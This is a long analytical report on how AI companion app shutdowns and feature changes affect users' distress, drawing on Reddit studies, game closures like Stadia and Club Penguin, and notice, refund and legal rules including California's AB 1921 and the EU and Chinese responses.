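Replika is a single case, and its users were unusually upset. Do and colleagues compared the 30 disruptions in their catalogue to learn which features of an ending predict distress. They had started with 152 apps on Google Play that people could use for companionship, kept the 79 with at least a million downloads, and searched the web for shutdowns, bans and unwelcome changes. They also searched for services that had already disappeared. The 30 disruptions happened between February 2023 and May 2026 and involve 19 platforms.

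The six types in the catalogue, from outright withdrawal to the loss of one way of reaching the companion, describe what changed. The risk also depends on whom a change affects and how the operator handles it. The researchers therefore scored every event as high or low on four risk factors, all of which an operator could judge before making the change.

| Risk factor | Question | Events that scored high | Example |
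|---|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | Does the change remove or severely restrict something users relied on to continue the relationship? | 22 of 30 | Replika's removal of erotic role-play |
| Population vulnerability | Does it directly affect a group that is known to be vulnerable? | 9 of 30 | Moxie, a robot for children |
| Communication deficit | Did the operator fail to explain beforehand what would change, for whom and when? | 20 of 30 | Replika, which gave no warning |
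| Transition-support deficit | Did the operator fail to offer any concrete help, such as data export, continued access, a refund, a farewell or crisis support? | 22 of 30 | Soulmate |

Two researchers scored the events separately, and their scores agreed well. Soulmate shows why they kept the last two factors apart. Its operator gave users a week's notice of the shutdown, which counted as adequate communication, but gave them no help with the ending.

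Do and colleagues next collected 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments about the 19 events that they could date and that had active Reddit communities. The posts and comments ran from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. The researchers used software to label whether each one expressed anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal thoughts or loneliness, and a separate word list to measure how pleasant and how agitated the language of grief was.

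They report most results as changes in odds, which are easy to misread. Suppose that 2% of posts in a community express anxiety (an invented figure). The odds are the posts that express anxiety divided by those that don't, which is 2/98, or 0.0204. A 10.1% rise multiplies the odds by 1.101, giving 0.0225. Dividing the new odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a share, and 0.0225/1.0225 is 2.2%. Out of 10,000 posts, about 220 would express anxiety instead of 200, so a 10.1% rise in odds does not mean that a tenth of users became anxious.

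The researchers then had to separate the effect of an event from whatever was happening anyway. Their model predicts each day's level of an expression, as the logarithm of its odds, by adding up several parts:

*level on day t = baseline + trend × t + controls + jump + change in trend × t*

Day 0 is the day of the event. The baseline and trend come mostly from the 90 days before it. The controls are the levels of the same expression in three communities that the event did not affect, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant, so that a bad week for everyone does not look like an effect of the event. The last two parts, the jump and the change in trend, apply only from day 0 on. The jump is the immediate change, and the change in trend shows whether the reaction grows or fades.

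The model estimates all 19 events together. It treats each event's jump as an average jump, plus an adjustment for each of the four risk factors, plus an amount specific to that event. The estimate for an event with little data therefore draws on data from the others, and the researchers can test whether events that score high on a factor had larger jumps.

| Expression | Comparison | Higher odds | 95% interval | What an invented 2% would become |
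|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | After an average event, against before | 10.1% | 0.3% to 21% | 2.20% |
| Suicidal thoughts | After an average event, against before | 11.5% | −1% to 25% | 2.22% |
| Stress | After an average event, against before | 5.8% | 0.2% to 12% | 2.11% |
| Suicidal thoughts | High against low relational discontinuity | 45.6% | 10% to 91% | 2.89% |
| Loneliness | High against low relational discontinuity | 35.2% | 3% to 77% | 2.69% |
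| Loneliness | No transition support against some | 49.2% | 7% to 108% | 2.95% |

The lower three rows compare two kinds of event. For example, the last row means that if lonely posts stayed at 2% after an event with some transition support, they would reach about 2.95% after an otherwise similar event without any. Given the model and the data, the true value has a 95% chance of falling within the interval.

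Relational discontinuity had the most consistent influence. Events that scored high on it also had larger jumps in stress and depression, and the language of grief was more agitated, though its words were more pleasant. De Freitas and colleagues found something similar at Replika, where "joyful" posts also increased after the change. When the researchers read these posts, they found that many were jokes, irony, professions of loyalty and fond memories.

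The gap in loneliness between events with and without support narrowed by about 3.8% a day, so on the model's central estimates it would close in roughly ten days. Poor communication made no clear difference at first, but depressed expression then rose faster where the operator had not explained the change. Population vulnerability had no clear effect in the model.

### How far to trust the numbers

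The 19 events were spread unevenly across the four factors, and one or two unusual cases can sway a comparison among so few. This is why the intervals in the table are wide. Some effects that Do and colleagues report, including the rise in suicidal expression after an average event, have intervals that include zero. The researchers kept the effects least likely to point in the wrong direction, accepting that about 5% of those kept might do so, and did not require intervals to exclude zero. Nine immediate effects of risk factors passed this test, but only the three in the table have intervals that exclude zero. The other six are best treated as possibilities for further study.

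The model also compares communities rather than individuals. Daily posts in the Replika community rose from 93 to 374 after the change. If upset users who seldom posted came to Reddit to complain, the share of distressed posts would rise even if nobody's health had changed. Their distress would be real, but the size of the increase would partly reflect a change in who was posting.

Classifier errors may also have distorted the results. Do and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the classifiers were right about 90% of the time. Even at that accuracy, most flagged posts could be false alarms, because most posts do not express suicidal thoughts. If 200 posts in 10,000 did, and the software classified 90% of each kind correctly, it would find 180 of them and wrongly flag 980 others. False alarms at a steady rate would mostly make a change harder to detect. But users who write about a companion's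 death may set off more of them, which would make the rise look larger than it was.

The catalogue is skewed toward changes that users objected to, so these results are too. The study also gave each event a single date and followed it for two weeks, so it could not separate distress at the announcement from distress at the shutdown, or show who was still struggling months later.

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) screened 977 studies from four databases and found 14 on how users respond when a companion is altered or lost. It concluded that such a loss may be linked to distress resembling that of a breakup, but that the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on a companion as a clinical disorder. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, which concerns mental-health apps, adds that distress may be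 an expected response when an app is suddenly withdrawn, and that a few users, such as those with delusional attachments, may face more extreme risk.

An operator can learn from Do and colleagues that distress tends to rise immediately, tends to rise more when users lose the relationship itself, and probably rises less when they get practical help. The last finding is the least certain, because operators that offer help may differ in other ways, such as having more money or making gentler changes. None of this lets an operator predict how many of its users will come to harm, but even a small rise in suicidal expression matters on a service with millions of users, whether or not the software's count is exact.

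### Scoring a closure before it happens

Lantern, a hypothetical companion app with 40,000 adult users, is running out of money. Its operator plans to email everyone 30 days before the shutdown, giving the date and explaining that all companions and chats will disappear. It plans no export, refund or farewell.

Lantern scores high on relational discontinuity, as did every withdrawal in the catalogue. It scores low on population vulnerability because it serves adults in general. Its communication deficit is low because the email covers what will happen, to whom and when, but its transition-support deficit is high. Soulmate, which also served a general audience, has the same profile.

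An operator that has to close cannot change the score on relational discontinuity or choose different users. It can change the score on transition support, for example by letting users download their chats and personas, and Do and colleagues found the largest difference in loneliness on this factor. But the score is only yes or no, so a single text file counts the same as a year of continued access, and Soulmate's week of notice counts the same as Lantern's month. An operator that adds a hasty export button to get a better score therefore has no reason to expect the full benefit.

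Lantern's low vulnerability score means that its operator has not singled out a vulnerable group, but many vulnerable people may still use the app. Do and colleagues scored an event high only if it directly affected a group whose vulnerability was clear beforehand, such as children or users of a therapy chatbot. This kept them from inferring vulnerability from the distress they were trying to explain. Lonely, isolated and distressed people also use general companion apps, and several of Banks's participants fitted that description.

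Lantern's own records could improve the estimate. Replika lets subscribers choose a relationship, such as friend, partner, spouse or mentor, and De Freitas and colleagues found that users in romantic relationships, and those with lifetime subscriptions, reported feeling closer to their companions. If Lantern has similar settings, the operator can count the users who chose "partner", have paid for more than a year and talk to the companion every day. That would show roughly how many people may need the most help, without anyone reading their conversations. The operator could also survey a random sample of users before the closure and, with their consent, again some months later, which Big Fish Games did not do for Faunasphere.

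### How the loss differs from the loss of a game

Players of an online world lose a place they shared. A crowd gathered at the same gate on World of Warcraft's last night in China, and Uru's players could agree on which fountain to rebuild. Soulmate's shutdown ended thousands of separate relationships in one day, each with a companion that no other user had known, so users had no common place to rebuild and could not help one another remember what they had lost. A game's operator can also see its community in guild rosters and friend lists, while a companion service's records link each user only to their own companion.

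Some of Banks's participants supported one another in forums, and many people compare experiences in the Reddit communities that Poonsiriwong and colleagues read. A forum on another company's site also stays up after the companion app shuts down. When The Gathering moved from Uru to There, its members had spent time together in Uru and could talk about specific evenings. A Soulmate user can describe a companion to strangers who know what such a loss is like, but none of them ever met that companion. People outside the forum may not take the loss seriously. Grief researchers call this kind of unrecognised grief disenfranchised, and Banks warns that people may go through it with no support.

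The most important difference may be who supplies the character. A player decides what an avatar does and says, which is partly why The Gathering's characters could survive a change of avatar. A companion's replies come from the operator's model, so a user who saves the persona and the chats still loses the model that produced the replies. In There, members of The Gathering could judge as a group whether a new version was the same character. A companion's user has to judge that alone, which may be part of why some users keep trying to repair the new version.

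A companion that answers can also seem to have something to lose. Knox and colleagues include the tendency to make users protective of their companions in a list of companions' harmful traits. They offer this as a hypothesis, but some Reddit posts fit it. After a change, one user wrote, "I am literally watching as they tear my companion apart piece by piece!" Players of Uru also mourned their avatars, but as lost parts of themselves.

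Only one study compares the two kinds of loss directly. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things no longer existed, including their Replika, a favourite game character, a favourite app and a pet. The users expected to mourn the Replika more than anything except the pet (64 against 75 on a 100-point scale). The disappointment they expected, however, did not differ significantly between the Replika and the game character.

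That result has a weakness. The researchers reached Replika users through the company's own Reddit and Discord channels, and some of these users may have cared little about games. A survey of Faunasphere's caretakers might have come out differently. A person's favourite game character is also not necessarily one they play.

Some users have known the same character both in a game and as an AI companion. Sixth Tone describes a Doubao user whose companion was a character from the game Genshin Impact, and who saw him as a complete person with his own preferences, pride and hidden vulnerabilities. When Doubao closed, she stood to lose the version that had been talking to her, but the closure did not affect the version in the game, whose lines its writers wrote for every player.

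## Announcing the closure: notice periods, refunds and legal duties

An operator closing a service has to decide how to tell its users and how much notice to give them, measured from the public announcement to the shutdown. It also has to decide when to stop taking money and how much to refund. Game companies have made these decisions for decades without settling on a standard. Lawmakers and officials in California, Brussels and Beijing have recently considered imposing one, though only those in Beijing had AI companions in mind.

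### How much warning users get

| Closure or rule | What it concerns | Notice in days |
|---|---|---|
| Soulmate, 2023 | AI companion app | About 7 |
| Faunasphere, 2011 | Browser game | About 30 |
| Taiwan's mandatory contract terms | Online games | 30 |
| California's AB 1921 | Paid games, had it become law | 60 |
| Kim Kardashian: Hollywood, 2024 | Mobile game | 96 |
| Google Stadia, 2022–23 | Game-streaming service | 111 |
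| Article 20 of China's 2026 Measures | AI services that imitate a human personality | No number |

Google announced on 29 September 2022 that it would close Stadia, and switched it off on 18 January 2023. Stadia ran games on Google's computers and streamed the picture to the player's screen, so people who had bought games there had no copies of their own. The publisher of Kim Kardashian: Hollywood, a phone game about becoming famous, announced on 3 January 2024 that the game would go offline on 8 April.

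Money probably explains part of the variation in notice periods. Google and Electronic Arts, which owned the studio behind the Kardashian game, could afford to run a product they no longer wanted for three more months. Soulmate had just changed owners. Taiwan is the only place in the table where a rule in force sets the notice period. The terms its government requires in online-game contracts oblige the operator to announce a closure publicly 30 days ahead, write to players at their registered contact details, and refund any credit they bought and have not used.

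Companion operators often give no useful warning. Six of the 11 withdrawals that Do and colleagues catalogued came without adequate explanation beforehand, as did all five cases in which an operator restricted what people could talk about. Chai's users discovered a new limit on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, when they hit it during a conversation. Explanations followed through Reddit comments and other channels.

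The length of a notice period matters less if users can do nothing during it. Engadget's *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote* reports that the operator of MultiVersus, a fighting game that closed in 2025, gave an update for offline play to everyone who logged in during its last few months. Players who did not log in during those months missed it. Soulmate's users had a week's notice, and the company gave them nothing to collect.

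### What the announcement should say

The June text of California's AB 1921, a bill on the closure of paid games, would have required an operator to tell users the closing date, the services that would end, the features players would lose, any known security risks, and how to keep playing or get a refund. The operator would have had to give this notice both in the game and on its website, according to the copy of the bill on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy (*AB 1921*, 2026).

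The list omits the reason for the shutdown and whether it is final. That may be tolerable for a game, but for a companion, finality may be the most important item, because users who think a loss is reversible can spend months trying to undo it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* proposes that operators give users explicit closure rather than leave them with an ambiguous loss, and reports that no major platform had deliberately designed its endings.

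The bill's two channels, a message in the app and a post on the company's website, also will not reach someone who has not opened the app for six weeks. Taiwan's requirement to write to players directly deals with this.

A notice for Wren, an invented companion service with 100,000 users, might read:

> Wren will close at 18:00 UTC on 30 June 2027. After that your companion will not reply, whichever plan you are on. We are closing because we can no longer pay for the computers that run it. This is final. We have no plan to reopen, and nobody has agreed to take Wren over. We stopped all sales and renewals today. Everyone keeps the access they have now until the closing date, free of charge. We will refund unused subscription time by 31 July, and you do not need to apply. You can download your chats and your companion's settings until 30 September.

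The notice gives two dates because conversations and account access may end on different days.

An operator may not know whether a closure is final. Blizzard described the end of its Chinese servers as a suspension, which turned out to be accurate, but players could not plan around it for more than a year. Character.AI's users are in a similar position while a court considers the sale of the company. The operator can still say what the outcome depends on and when it expects to know. If that date passes without news, it should say so that day, because users may otherwise come up with their own explanation.

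Operators should take the same care with the reason they give for closing. A vague phrase such as "evolving our product" does nothing to discourage users from believing that the company is holding their companion captive, still intact. A specific reason won't persuade everyone, and people will check it. If an operator cites a new law while its competitors continue under the same law, it should explain why it chose to close rather than adapt.

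### Stadia's refunds, and when to stop selling

Google refunded all games and add-ons bought in the Stadia store and Stadia hardware bought from Google's own shop, and let most customers keep the hardware. It did not refund past payments for Stadia Pro, the monthly subscription, but it stopped charging for Pro on the day of the announcement and kept it running until Stadia closed.

Google refunded hardware, games and add-ons, but not Pro subscription fees for months that customers had already used. A hypothetical customer who had paid $80 for a controller set, $150 for three games, $20 for an add-on and $100 for ten months of Pro would have received $250 of the $350 back.

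Under the same principle, users of an AI companion would get very little back. Someone who had paid $10 a month for three years, or $360 in total, would get no refund. But a user who paid $60 for an annual plan on 1 March would get $40 back if the service closed on 30 June, because eight of the twelve months would be unused.

Lifetime subscriptions, which Replika and some other companion apps have sold, are harder to refund because nobody agreed how long a lifetime was. Suppose a user paid $200 ten months before the closure. If the operator counts a lifetime as two years, it owes about $117, and if it counts five years, about $167. Under Stadia's principle, it would refund the full $200, since the buyer paid for something to keep. That seems the fairest approach, and it also removes the operator's temptation to choose a short lifetime when it closes.

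Google closed the Stadia store on the day it announced the shutdown. AB 1921 would have allowed sales until the day before closing, provided the operator told prospective buyers about the shutdown, but it also guaranteed each buyer a remedy. A companion service that owes no remedy should stop sales and automatic renewals when it announces its closure. Otherwise an annual plan could renew ten days before the end, and the user would have to seek a refund from a company that is laying off its support staff.

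A company closing an AI companion service should stop accepting new users, including free ones, on the day it announces the closure, because a person who starts talking to a companion in its last month can only grow attached to it and then lose it.

The period before the announcement is harder to handle. In July 2022, two months before Google announced the closure, Stadia's staff told a worried customer on Twitter that the service was not shutting down. A company cannot publish every doubt about its future, and doing so might cause the failure it fears. It can, however, quietly stop selling lifetime and annual plans once closure becomes likely. But a company short of cash wants exactly those sales, because they bring in a year's money or more at once.

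### Whether a warning softens the loss

The experiment in *No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of advance notice directly. Twenty-six people interacted with an AI companion in an immersive setting, and the interaction ended either suddenly or after notice. Those given notice reported a smaller sense of loss, above all less sadness (p = .011). After adjustment for other factors, notice accounted for about a quarter of the remaining variation in loss scores.

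The benefit looked largest among people who felt most strongly connected to the companion. The gap between warned and unwarned participants was 1.55 standard deviations for them and 0.81 for the rest, both large by the usual conventions. But 26 people are very few to divide this way. If they split evenly, with six or seven in each combination of attachment and warning, a rough 95% interval for the benefit would run from 0.3 to 2.8 among the strongly attached and from −0.3 to 1.9 among the others. These ranges overlap so much that the extra benefit for attached users is only a reasonable guess.

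Kim and colleagues also found no commercial harm from the warning. But with 13 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than about one standard deviation, so it would probably have missed a moderate fall in people's willingness to pay or return.

In the Reddit data that Do and colleagues analysed, poor communication made no clear difference at first, but afterwards the odds that a post expressed depression rose about 1.4% a day faster. If that continued for two weeks, the odds would be about 21% higher than otherwise, which would raise a hypothetical 2% share of posts expressing depression to about 2.4%. The interval for the daily figure runs from slightly below zero to 3.2%, so the true effect could be nothing or more than twice the estimate.

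These results seem to conflict, since warning helped at once in the experiment but made no immediate difference on Reddit. The difference may arise because the Reddit study gave each event only one date. For example, one companion app might announce its closure 30 days ahead while another vanishes overnight. If day 0 is the day people learn the news, users of both apps get bad news that day, and posts in both communities may jump by the same amount. The study follows each event for 14 days, so its data on the first app would end before the companion had gone and would not include any relief that the warning brought at the actual closure.

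If day 0 is instead the day of the shutdown, the model's baseline period includes the distress caused by the announcement. The final jump would then look smaller for the app that gave warning, making advance notice seem more helpful than it is.

The two studies also made different comparisons. The experiment compared some warning with none for the same ending. The Reddit study compared communities that differed in many other ways, and its yes-or-no score for communication did not capture the length of notice. The studies measured different reactions too. A person can feel less sad at parting because they expected it, and a community's mood can fall further over a fortnight because nobody explained what happened. These effects are compatible, and both would be consistent with proper warning helping people.

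The experiment is the better evidence that warning causes relief, because the researchers controlled who was warned. But its participants were losing a companion that the researchers had supplied, so the Reddit evidence is better for understanding people with real attachments. Together they support telling users in advance and explaining the change. Neither shows how much notice to give, and nobody has compared a week's notice with a month's or a season's.

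### The price of more time

Every additional day of notice costs money. Staff start looking for other jobs once they know the end date, and the first to leave may be those who moderate conversations or answer users in distress. A long notice might also prolong users' distress by giving them weeks to dread the date, though no study has measured this. In Do and colleagues' data, anxiety, stress and depression faded faster after changes that deeply affected the relationship, which suggests that people begin to adjust once the event has happened. Users waiting for a shutdown may not be able to start adjusting. On the other hand, some of Soulmate's users spent their last days deciding with the companion what to do next, and they had only a week to do it.

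The cost is easier to estimate. For Wren, the following assumptions are invented but meant to be realistic:

- On a normal day, 40,000 of the 100,000 users talk to their companions and receive 60 replies each, or 2.4 million replies in all.
- For each reply the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 150. At $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, a reply costs about a tenth of a cent, and a day of replies about $2,600.
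- Storage, the app and other hosting cost $500 a day.
- Six people have to stay, at $12,000 a month each, with a 25% bonus for staying to the end.
- Use falls to 70% of its usual level in the second month and to 50% in the third. The hosting and staff costs do not fall.

| Extra notice | Replies | Hosting | Staff | Total | Per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $78,000 | $15,000 | $90,000 | $183,000 | $1.83 |
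| 60 days | $132,000 | $30,000 | $180,000 | $342,000 | $3.42 |
| 90 days | $171,000 | $45,000 | $270,000 | $486,000 | $4.86 |

Before its bankruptcy, Character.AI was losing 67 to 75 cents a month per monthly user. Wren's replies cost about 78 cents per user in the first month, before any income, so the figures are at least the right order of magnitude.

Staff are the largest cost, and their share grows as users leave. An expensive model could matter even more. If the model were ten times as expensive, 90 extra days would cost about $2 million, and a company that rents its model from a supplier may have little control over the price. Subscriptions could offset some of this. If 5,000 users keep paying $10 a month, they bring in $50,000 in the first 30 days, more than a quarter of the cost. That income is the main argument against ending renewals at once. An operator that needs the money could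 ask subscribers to opt in to each further month, which is more honest than charging them by default.

Wren could also give users more time for less money by keeping accounts open for downloads after the companions stop replying. This would require only hosting and perhaps one engineer, or about $30,000 for each 30 days. Users need the companion running to say goodbye, but not to save a file. The first month of full service reaches everyone who opens the app at least monthly, while later months reach fewer new people and cost almost as much. For a service like Wren, a month or so of full service followed by two or three months of open accounts seems a better use of money than three months of full service.

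### California's Protect Our Games Act

The main attempt to make notice of a shutdown a legal duty is California's AB 1921, which Assemblymember Chris Ward introduced in February 2026. It grew out of the closure of The Crew, a racing game that Ubisoft released in 2014 and whose servers it shut down in 2024. People played the game largely alone, but it needed a constant connection, so buyers lost all of it. The campaign Stop Killing Games formed in response, according to *AB 1921 (Ward)* (2026), an analysis prepared for the California State Assembly's floor vote. The bill went further than existing California law, which required sellers to disclose that a digital "purchase" is a licence they can revoke.

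Besides the 60 days' notice, the bill required the operator to offer each buyer at least one remedy from the closing day:

- a version of the game that works without the operator
- a patch that makes the buyer's copy work without the operator
- the documentation needed to host a private or community server
- the server software itself
- a refund

The June amendments changed the refund from the price the buyer had paid to the highest price the operator had charged in the previous 12 months. Under that rule, if a game launched at $60 and sold for at most $15 in its final year, a buyer who had paid $60 and one who had paid $5 in a sale would each get $15 back.

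The bill excluded subscription-only services, free games, and games that the seller cannot take away after the sale. It covered only games first sold or rereleased from 2028, a year later than in the earlier version. Only the state's Attorney General or a district attorney could sue, so a player who got no notice would have had to persuade a prosecutor to act. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1921 (Ward)* (2026) put the cost of active enforcement at a few hundred thousand dollars a year or more.

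The Entertainment Software Association, which represents the large game publishers, opposed the bill. It estimated that the bill could affect hundreds of thousands of games and millions of transactions a month. It also argued that the bill misunderstood digital ownership, that software naturally becomes obsolete, and that a duty to keep games playable indefinitely could conflict with licences held by other companies. *Sending Games to a Farm Upstate*, from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, similarly argues that a game designed around a live service can no longer work as intended once support ends.

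The licensing objection has merit. When Bossa Studios closed Worlds Adrift, it could not publish code that belonged to others. But the bill did not require games to stay playable indefinitely, and a studio that could not hand anything over could pay refunds instead, so the objection is about cost. Refunds could be expensive for a game that sold well and then failed, and they would be due just when the game had stopped earning money. The association's count of games is less persuasive. Since the bill left out older games, the number covered would have started small in 2028 and grown from there.

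The Assembly passed the bill by 43 votes to 16 in May. On 29 June, four members of the Senate's business committee voted for it, three voted against and four abstained, leaving it short of a majority of the committee's 11 members (LegiScan, *CA AB1921*, 2026). The committee then agreed unanimously to allow another vote, but LegiScan records none. The legislature has since adjourned in the second year of a two-year session, so the bill is dead (Alajaji, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, 2026). At least one European summary, *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026), wrongly reports that the committee passed it.

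A campaign volunteer told supporters that the industry had sent a lobbyist while the campaign had no paid staff and nobody lobbying in person. Engadget reports that the campaign plans to return next session, try other states, and consider a federal bill.

### The European reply and the Chinese Measures

The same campaign petitioned the European Union, under the name Stop Destroying Videogames, for a law requiring publishers to leave games playable after they stop supporting them. The petition collected over 1.29 million valid signatures and reached the required thresholds in 24 member states, according to the European Commission (2026). The Commission replied on 16 June 2026.

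The European Commission declined to propose a requirement that video games remain playable. Its *Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative* (2026) gives publishers' intellectual property rights as one reason. William Fry's *EU Declines Video Game Playability Mandate* (2026), a law firm's commentary, lists others: the confidential information a game may contain, the cost of keeping it running, and the security risks of unmaintained software.

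Instead, the Commission promised to open talks with publishers and consumer groups by the end of 2026 on a voluntary code of conduct for the end of a game's life. The code may cover labels that warn buyers a game could be discontinued, and partnerships with museums and archives. The European Games Developer Federation (EGDF), which brings together 27 national trade associations, supports a code that relies on existing consumer law and on preservation by museums and archives. A code that the industry helps to write and can choose to ignore is much weaker than what the campaigners asked for, and they have turned to the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the EU is still drafting.

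The Commission also argued that existing law protects players. Sellers must tell customers before they sign up how long a contract lasts and how it can end. If a company ends a service earlier than the contract says, or earlier than customers could reasonably expect, customers may be entitled to a proportionate refund. A French lawsuit will soon test how far this protection extends. The consumer association UFC-Que Choisir sued Ubisoft in March 2026 over The Crew. Ubisoft did not refund buyers when the game closed, and says they had only a limited licence that it could revoke. The court will have to decide whether buyers could reasonably have expected the game to last longer than ten years.

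Of the rules discussed here, only China's Measures on human-like AI services, which prompted several companies to withdraw users' characters, were written for AI companions. Article 20 requires providers to notify users in advance when a service ends, but does not say how far in advance. A company that gives three days' notice and one that gives three months' can both say they have complied, unless regulators or courts later decide what counts as adequate.

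The agencies issued the Measures in April, at least 76 days before they took effect, so a provider that closed its companions because of the rules could have given its users much of that time as notice. A regulator that wants people to get proper notice could set one date by which companies must announce what they will withdraw and a later date by which they must withdraw it.

### Users who bought nothing

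If a legislature copied AB 1921 and replaced "digital game" with "AI companion", the law would protect almost nobody, because it would exempt free products and subscriptions, and few companion apps sell a copy outright. For example, if 95,000 of Wren's users pay nothing and 5,000 subscribe by the month, the law would protect none of them.

Dropping the exemptions would not fix the problem, because the remedies also depend on a purchase. Wren's 5,000 subscribers have on average half a month of paid time left, worth $25,000 in total. A law requiring Wren to refund this money would return a small sum to one user in twenty. Thirty more days of service would cost about seven times as much and reach everyone. A refund worked as a remedy for Stadia's customers because they could spend it on the same games elsewhere. Users of a companion cannot buy the same one elsewhere, and someone who talked to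 it every night for two years on the free plan has no payment to claim back.

EU law protects users better on this point, because its rules on digital services are not limited to games and can cover services that people get in exchange for personal data instead of money. But users who paid no money have nothing to be refunded. Among companion users, lifetime subscribers probably have the strongest claim, since they can argue that they reasonably expected the service to last more than a few months.

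Purchase rules also don't address the removal of a single companion from a platform that stays open, because the subscriber still receives the service on the invoice. AB 1921's definition of "ordinary use" might help. It was based on the core features that a buyer could reasonably expect from the operator's advertising of the game. If an operator advertised romantic conversation and then removed it, as Replika did with erotic role-play, a similar definition might treat the change as the end of ordinary use even though the app still opened.

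Article 20 attaches the duty to the kind of service, so it does not depend on a purchase. A rule for companions could do the same and add a fixed minimum notice period, owed to anyone who had used the service in, say, the past six months, whether or not they had paid. It would need an exception for when a regulator orders an immediate stop because the service is dangerous. The hardest case would be an operator that has run out of money and can't pay to keep the service running for 30 days' notice. A regulator could require large companion services to set that money aside while they are still financially healthy. On Wren's figures, the deposit would be less than two dollars per user, or about nine dollars with the more expensive model.

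## Preparing farewells and supporting users

Game companies and players have used the notice period before a shutdown in very different ways. Some developers wrote the shutdown into the game's story and staged it as an event. Others kept the servers running until the announced closing time and left the farewells to the players.

### Endings that operators staged

The Matrix Online, which continued the story of the Matrix films, closed on 31 July 2009 with fewer than 500 active players. Its producer, Daniel Myers, described the preparations in Kotaku's *When An MMO Dies*. In the game's last few months, his team reactivated old accounts, made the game free, raised every character far above the usual maximum level and switched on all the events of the past five years. One programmer kept three copies of the game open throughout the final week to trigger events on all three servers.

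The team also planned to crush every character at the end. Engadget's *Wake Up* (2009), an eyewitness account, describes explosions, lightning and oddly coloured skies, then a blue sky, then the crushing. According to Game Developer, a trade publication, server glitches spoiled the effect. It may have worked on one server and failed on another.

Tabula Rasa, a science-fiction game in which human soldiers fought an alien army, ended on 28 February 2009 with a battle that the players were meant to lose. Remo (2009), in *Tabula Rasa To Go Out With A Dark, Unusual Bang*, reported that the developers had made the game free and were still releasing new content two weeks before the end. According to Altered Gamer's *The History, Development, and Demise of Tabula Rasa*, the developers also gave everyone strong equipment and items that sped up progress, so a new player could reach the top level in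 a few hours and join the finale. On the last night, developers reportedly controlled the invading aliens themselves. Players lost base after base and fell back to Earth.

Staging Point's *Witness to the end* describes the practical problems met by a blogger who joined for the occasion. The game was nearly unplayable for the first hour or so because players whose own servers had closed earlier that day had crowded onto the last server, along with sightseers like him. Despite the giveaways, he arrived with a weak character that lasted about two seconds, and he had to log off before the end. Altered Gamer's *Tabula Rasa End Game Event* explains that the developers ran the last stand on several parallel copies of the same map to reduce the lag. In that account the humans win, but in Rock Paper Shotgun's *This Is The End* (2009), which calls the ending "spectacular, but certainly not happy",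 both sides are destroyed. Perhaps players on different copies saw different outcomes.

Disney's farewell to Club Penguin in 2017 paid more attention to each player's history. Bobbi Rieger, a community manager, told PC Gamer that her team published a page-and-a-half letter to players and refunded annual subscribers in full. The team also designed a jacket for members' penguins that showed how many years they had belonged, from one to eleven. Players could get the jacket only in the last months, and they wore it to a farewell party with fireworks. The team struggled to choose a closing time when children around the world could attend. Rieger logged in at midnight, stayed until the servers stopped, and cried.

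Few games go this far. Kill Screen's *Apocalypse Now (& Again)* notes that most simply hand out powerful equipment or faster progress.

### Endings that players made

When Warner Bros. closed the fantasy game Asheron's Call in 2017, after 17 years, it held no farewell event. Thousands of players gathered in their favourite towns, took pictures and said goodbye. PC Gamer's *Witness the last moments of Asheron's Call, a 17-year-old MMO* also describes players who marked the end differently. A 74-year-old grandfather who had played since 1999 stayed away because he had already said his goodbyes. A woman who had quit years earlier came back to show her son the town where her character grew up. Another player, who could not be there at the end, planned to create a new character the night before and play as he had on his first day.

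EA-Land, formerly The Sims Online, was a game about socialising. Paul Monaco joined it after his wife died following a long illness, and he told the design podcast 99% Invisible that it helped him get back into living. On the last night, players exchanged virtual hugs and listened to Spike, a DJ on a radio station that played inside the game. Spike broke down as he thanked them, gave out his contact details and played "Time to Say Goodbye". Henry Lowood, an archivist at Stanford University, had the final hours recorded because the software without its players would show future historians an empty world. After the shutdown began, the trees flickered, the people froze and vanished, and finally an error message appeared.

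Player-organised gatherings can also overload the servers. Before the superhero game City of Heroes closed in 2012, players filled one of its parks to support the studio. GamesRadar+'s *7 online worlds that ended while people were still playing* reports that the turnout crashed several servers and that some people missed the final moments while trying to log in.

Nobody has compared players who had a staged ending, players who held their own gathering and players who had no farewell, so there is no direct evidence that either kind of farewell eased the loss. Myers saw players of The Matrix Online go through denial, anger and sadness, and said that not all reached acceptance, even with a lavish send-off.

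The best measurements come from a test version of the fantasy game ArcheAge, which ran for about eleven weeks before its makers deleted every character. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analysed 275 million records of its 81,174 players' actions. As the end approached, players sent more in-game mail and formed more groups, and public chat did not become sadder. Players largely stopped completing quests and improving their characters. Only 334 of them, about 0.4%, killed a character on their own side in the last two weeks.

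This suggests that players turn to one another when progress no longer counts, so free access and shared events suit the last days of a game. But the testers had known about the deletion from the start, and the game was still to be released. The records also end at the deletion, so they don't show how anyone felt afterward.

### A last conversation

In a game, people can say goodbye to each other, and the operator mostly needs to provide a place to do it. Users of the AI companion app Soulmate held digital funerals in 2023, but each was losing a different companion, so the operator could not have held a single farewell event for all of them.

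Companion users don't have to be online at the same time, so instead of a single finale, each could choose a time for a last conversation during the final week. This would avoid Club Penguin's problem with time zones and most of the risk of a crash. Under the earlier assumptions, Wren, the invented service with 100,000 users, normally sends about 28 replies a second. If 60,000 users came back for the last two hours and received 30 replies each, Wren would have to send 250 a second, about nine times as many.

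*"Death" of a Chatbot* contains the most developed proposal for what such a conversation should do. Poonsiriwong and colleagues derived four design principles from psychological theory and from the patterns of loss they found in Reddit posts. They illustrated each principle with mock-up screens that show the companion as a small cloud, since people know that clouds form and disperse.

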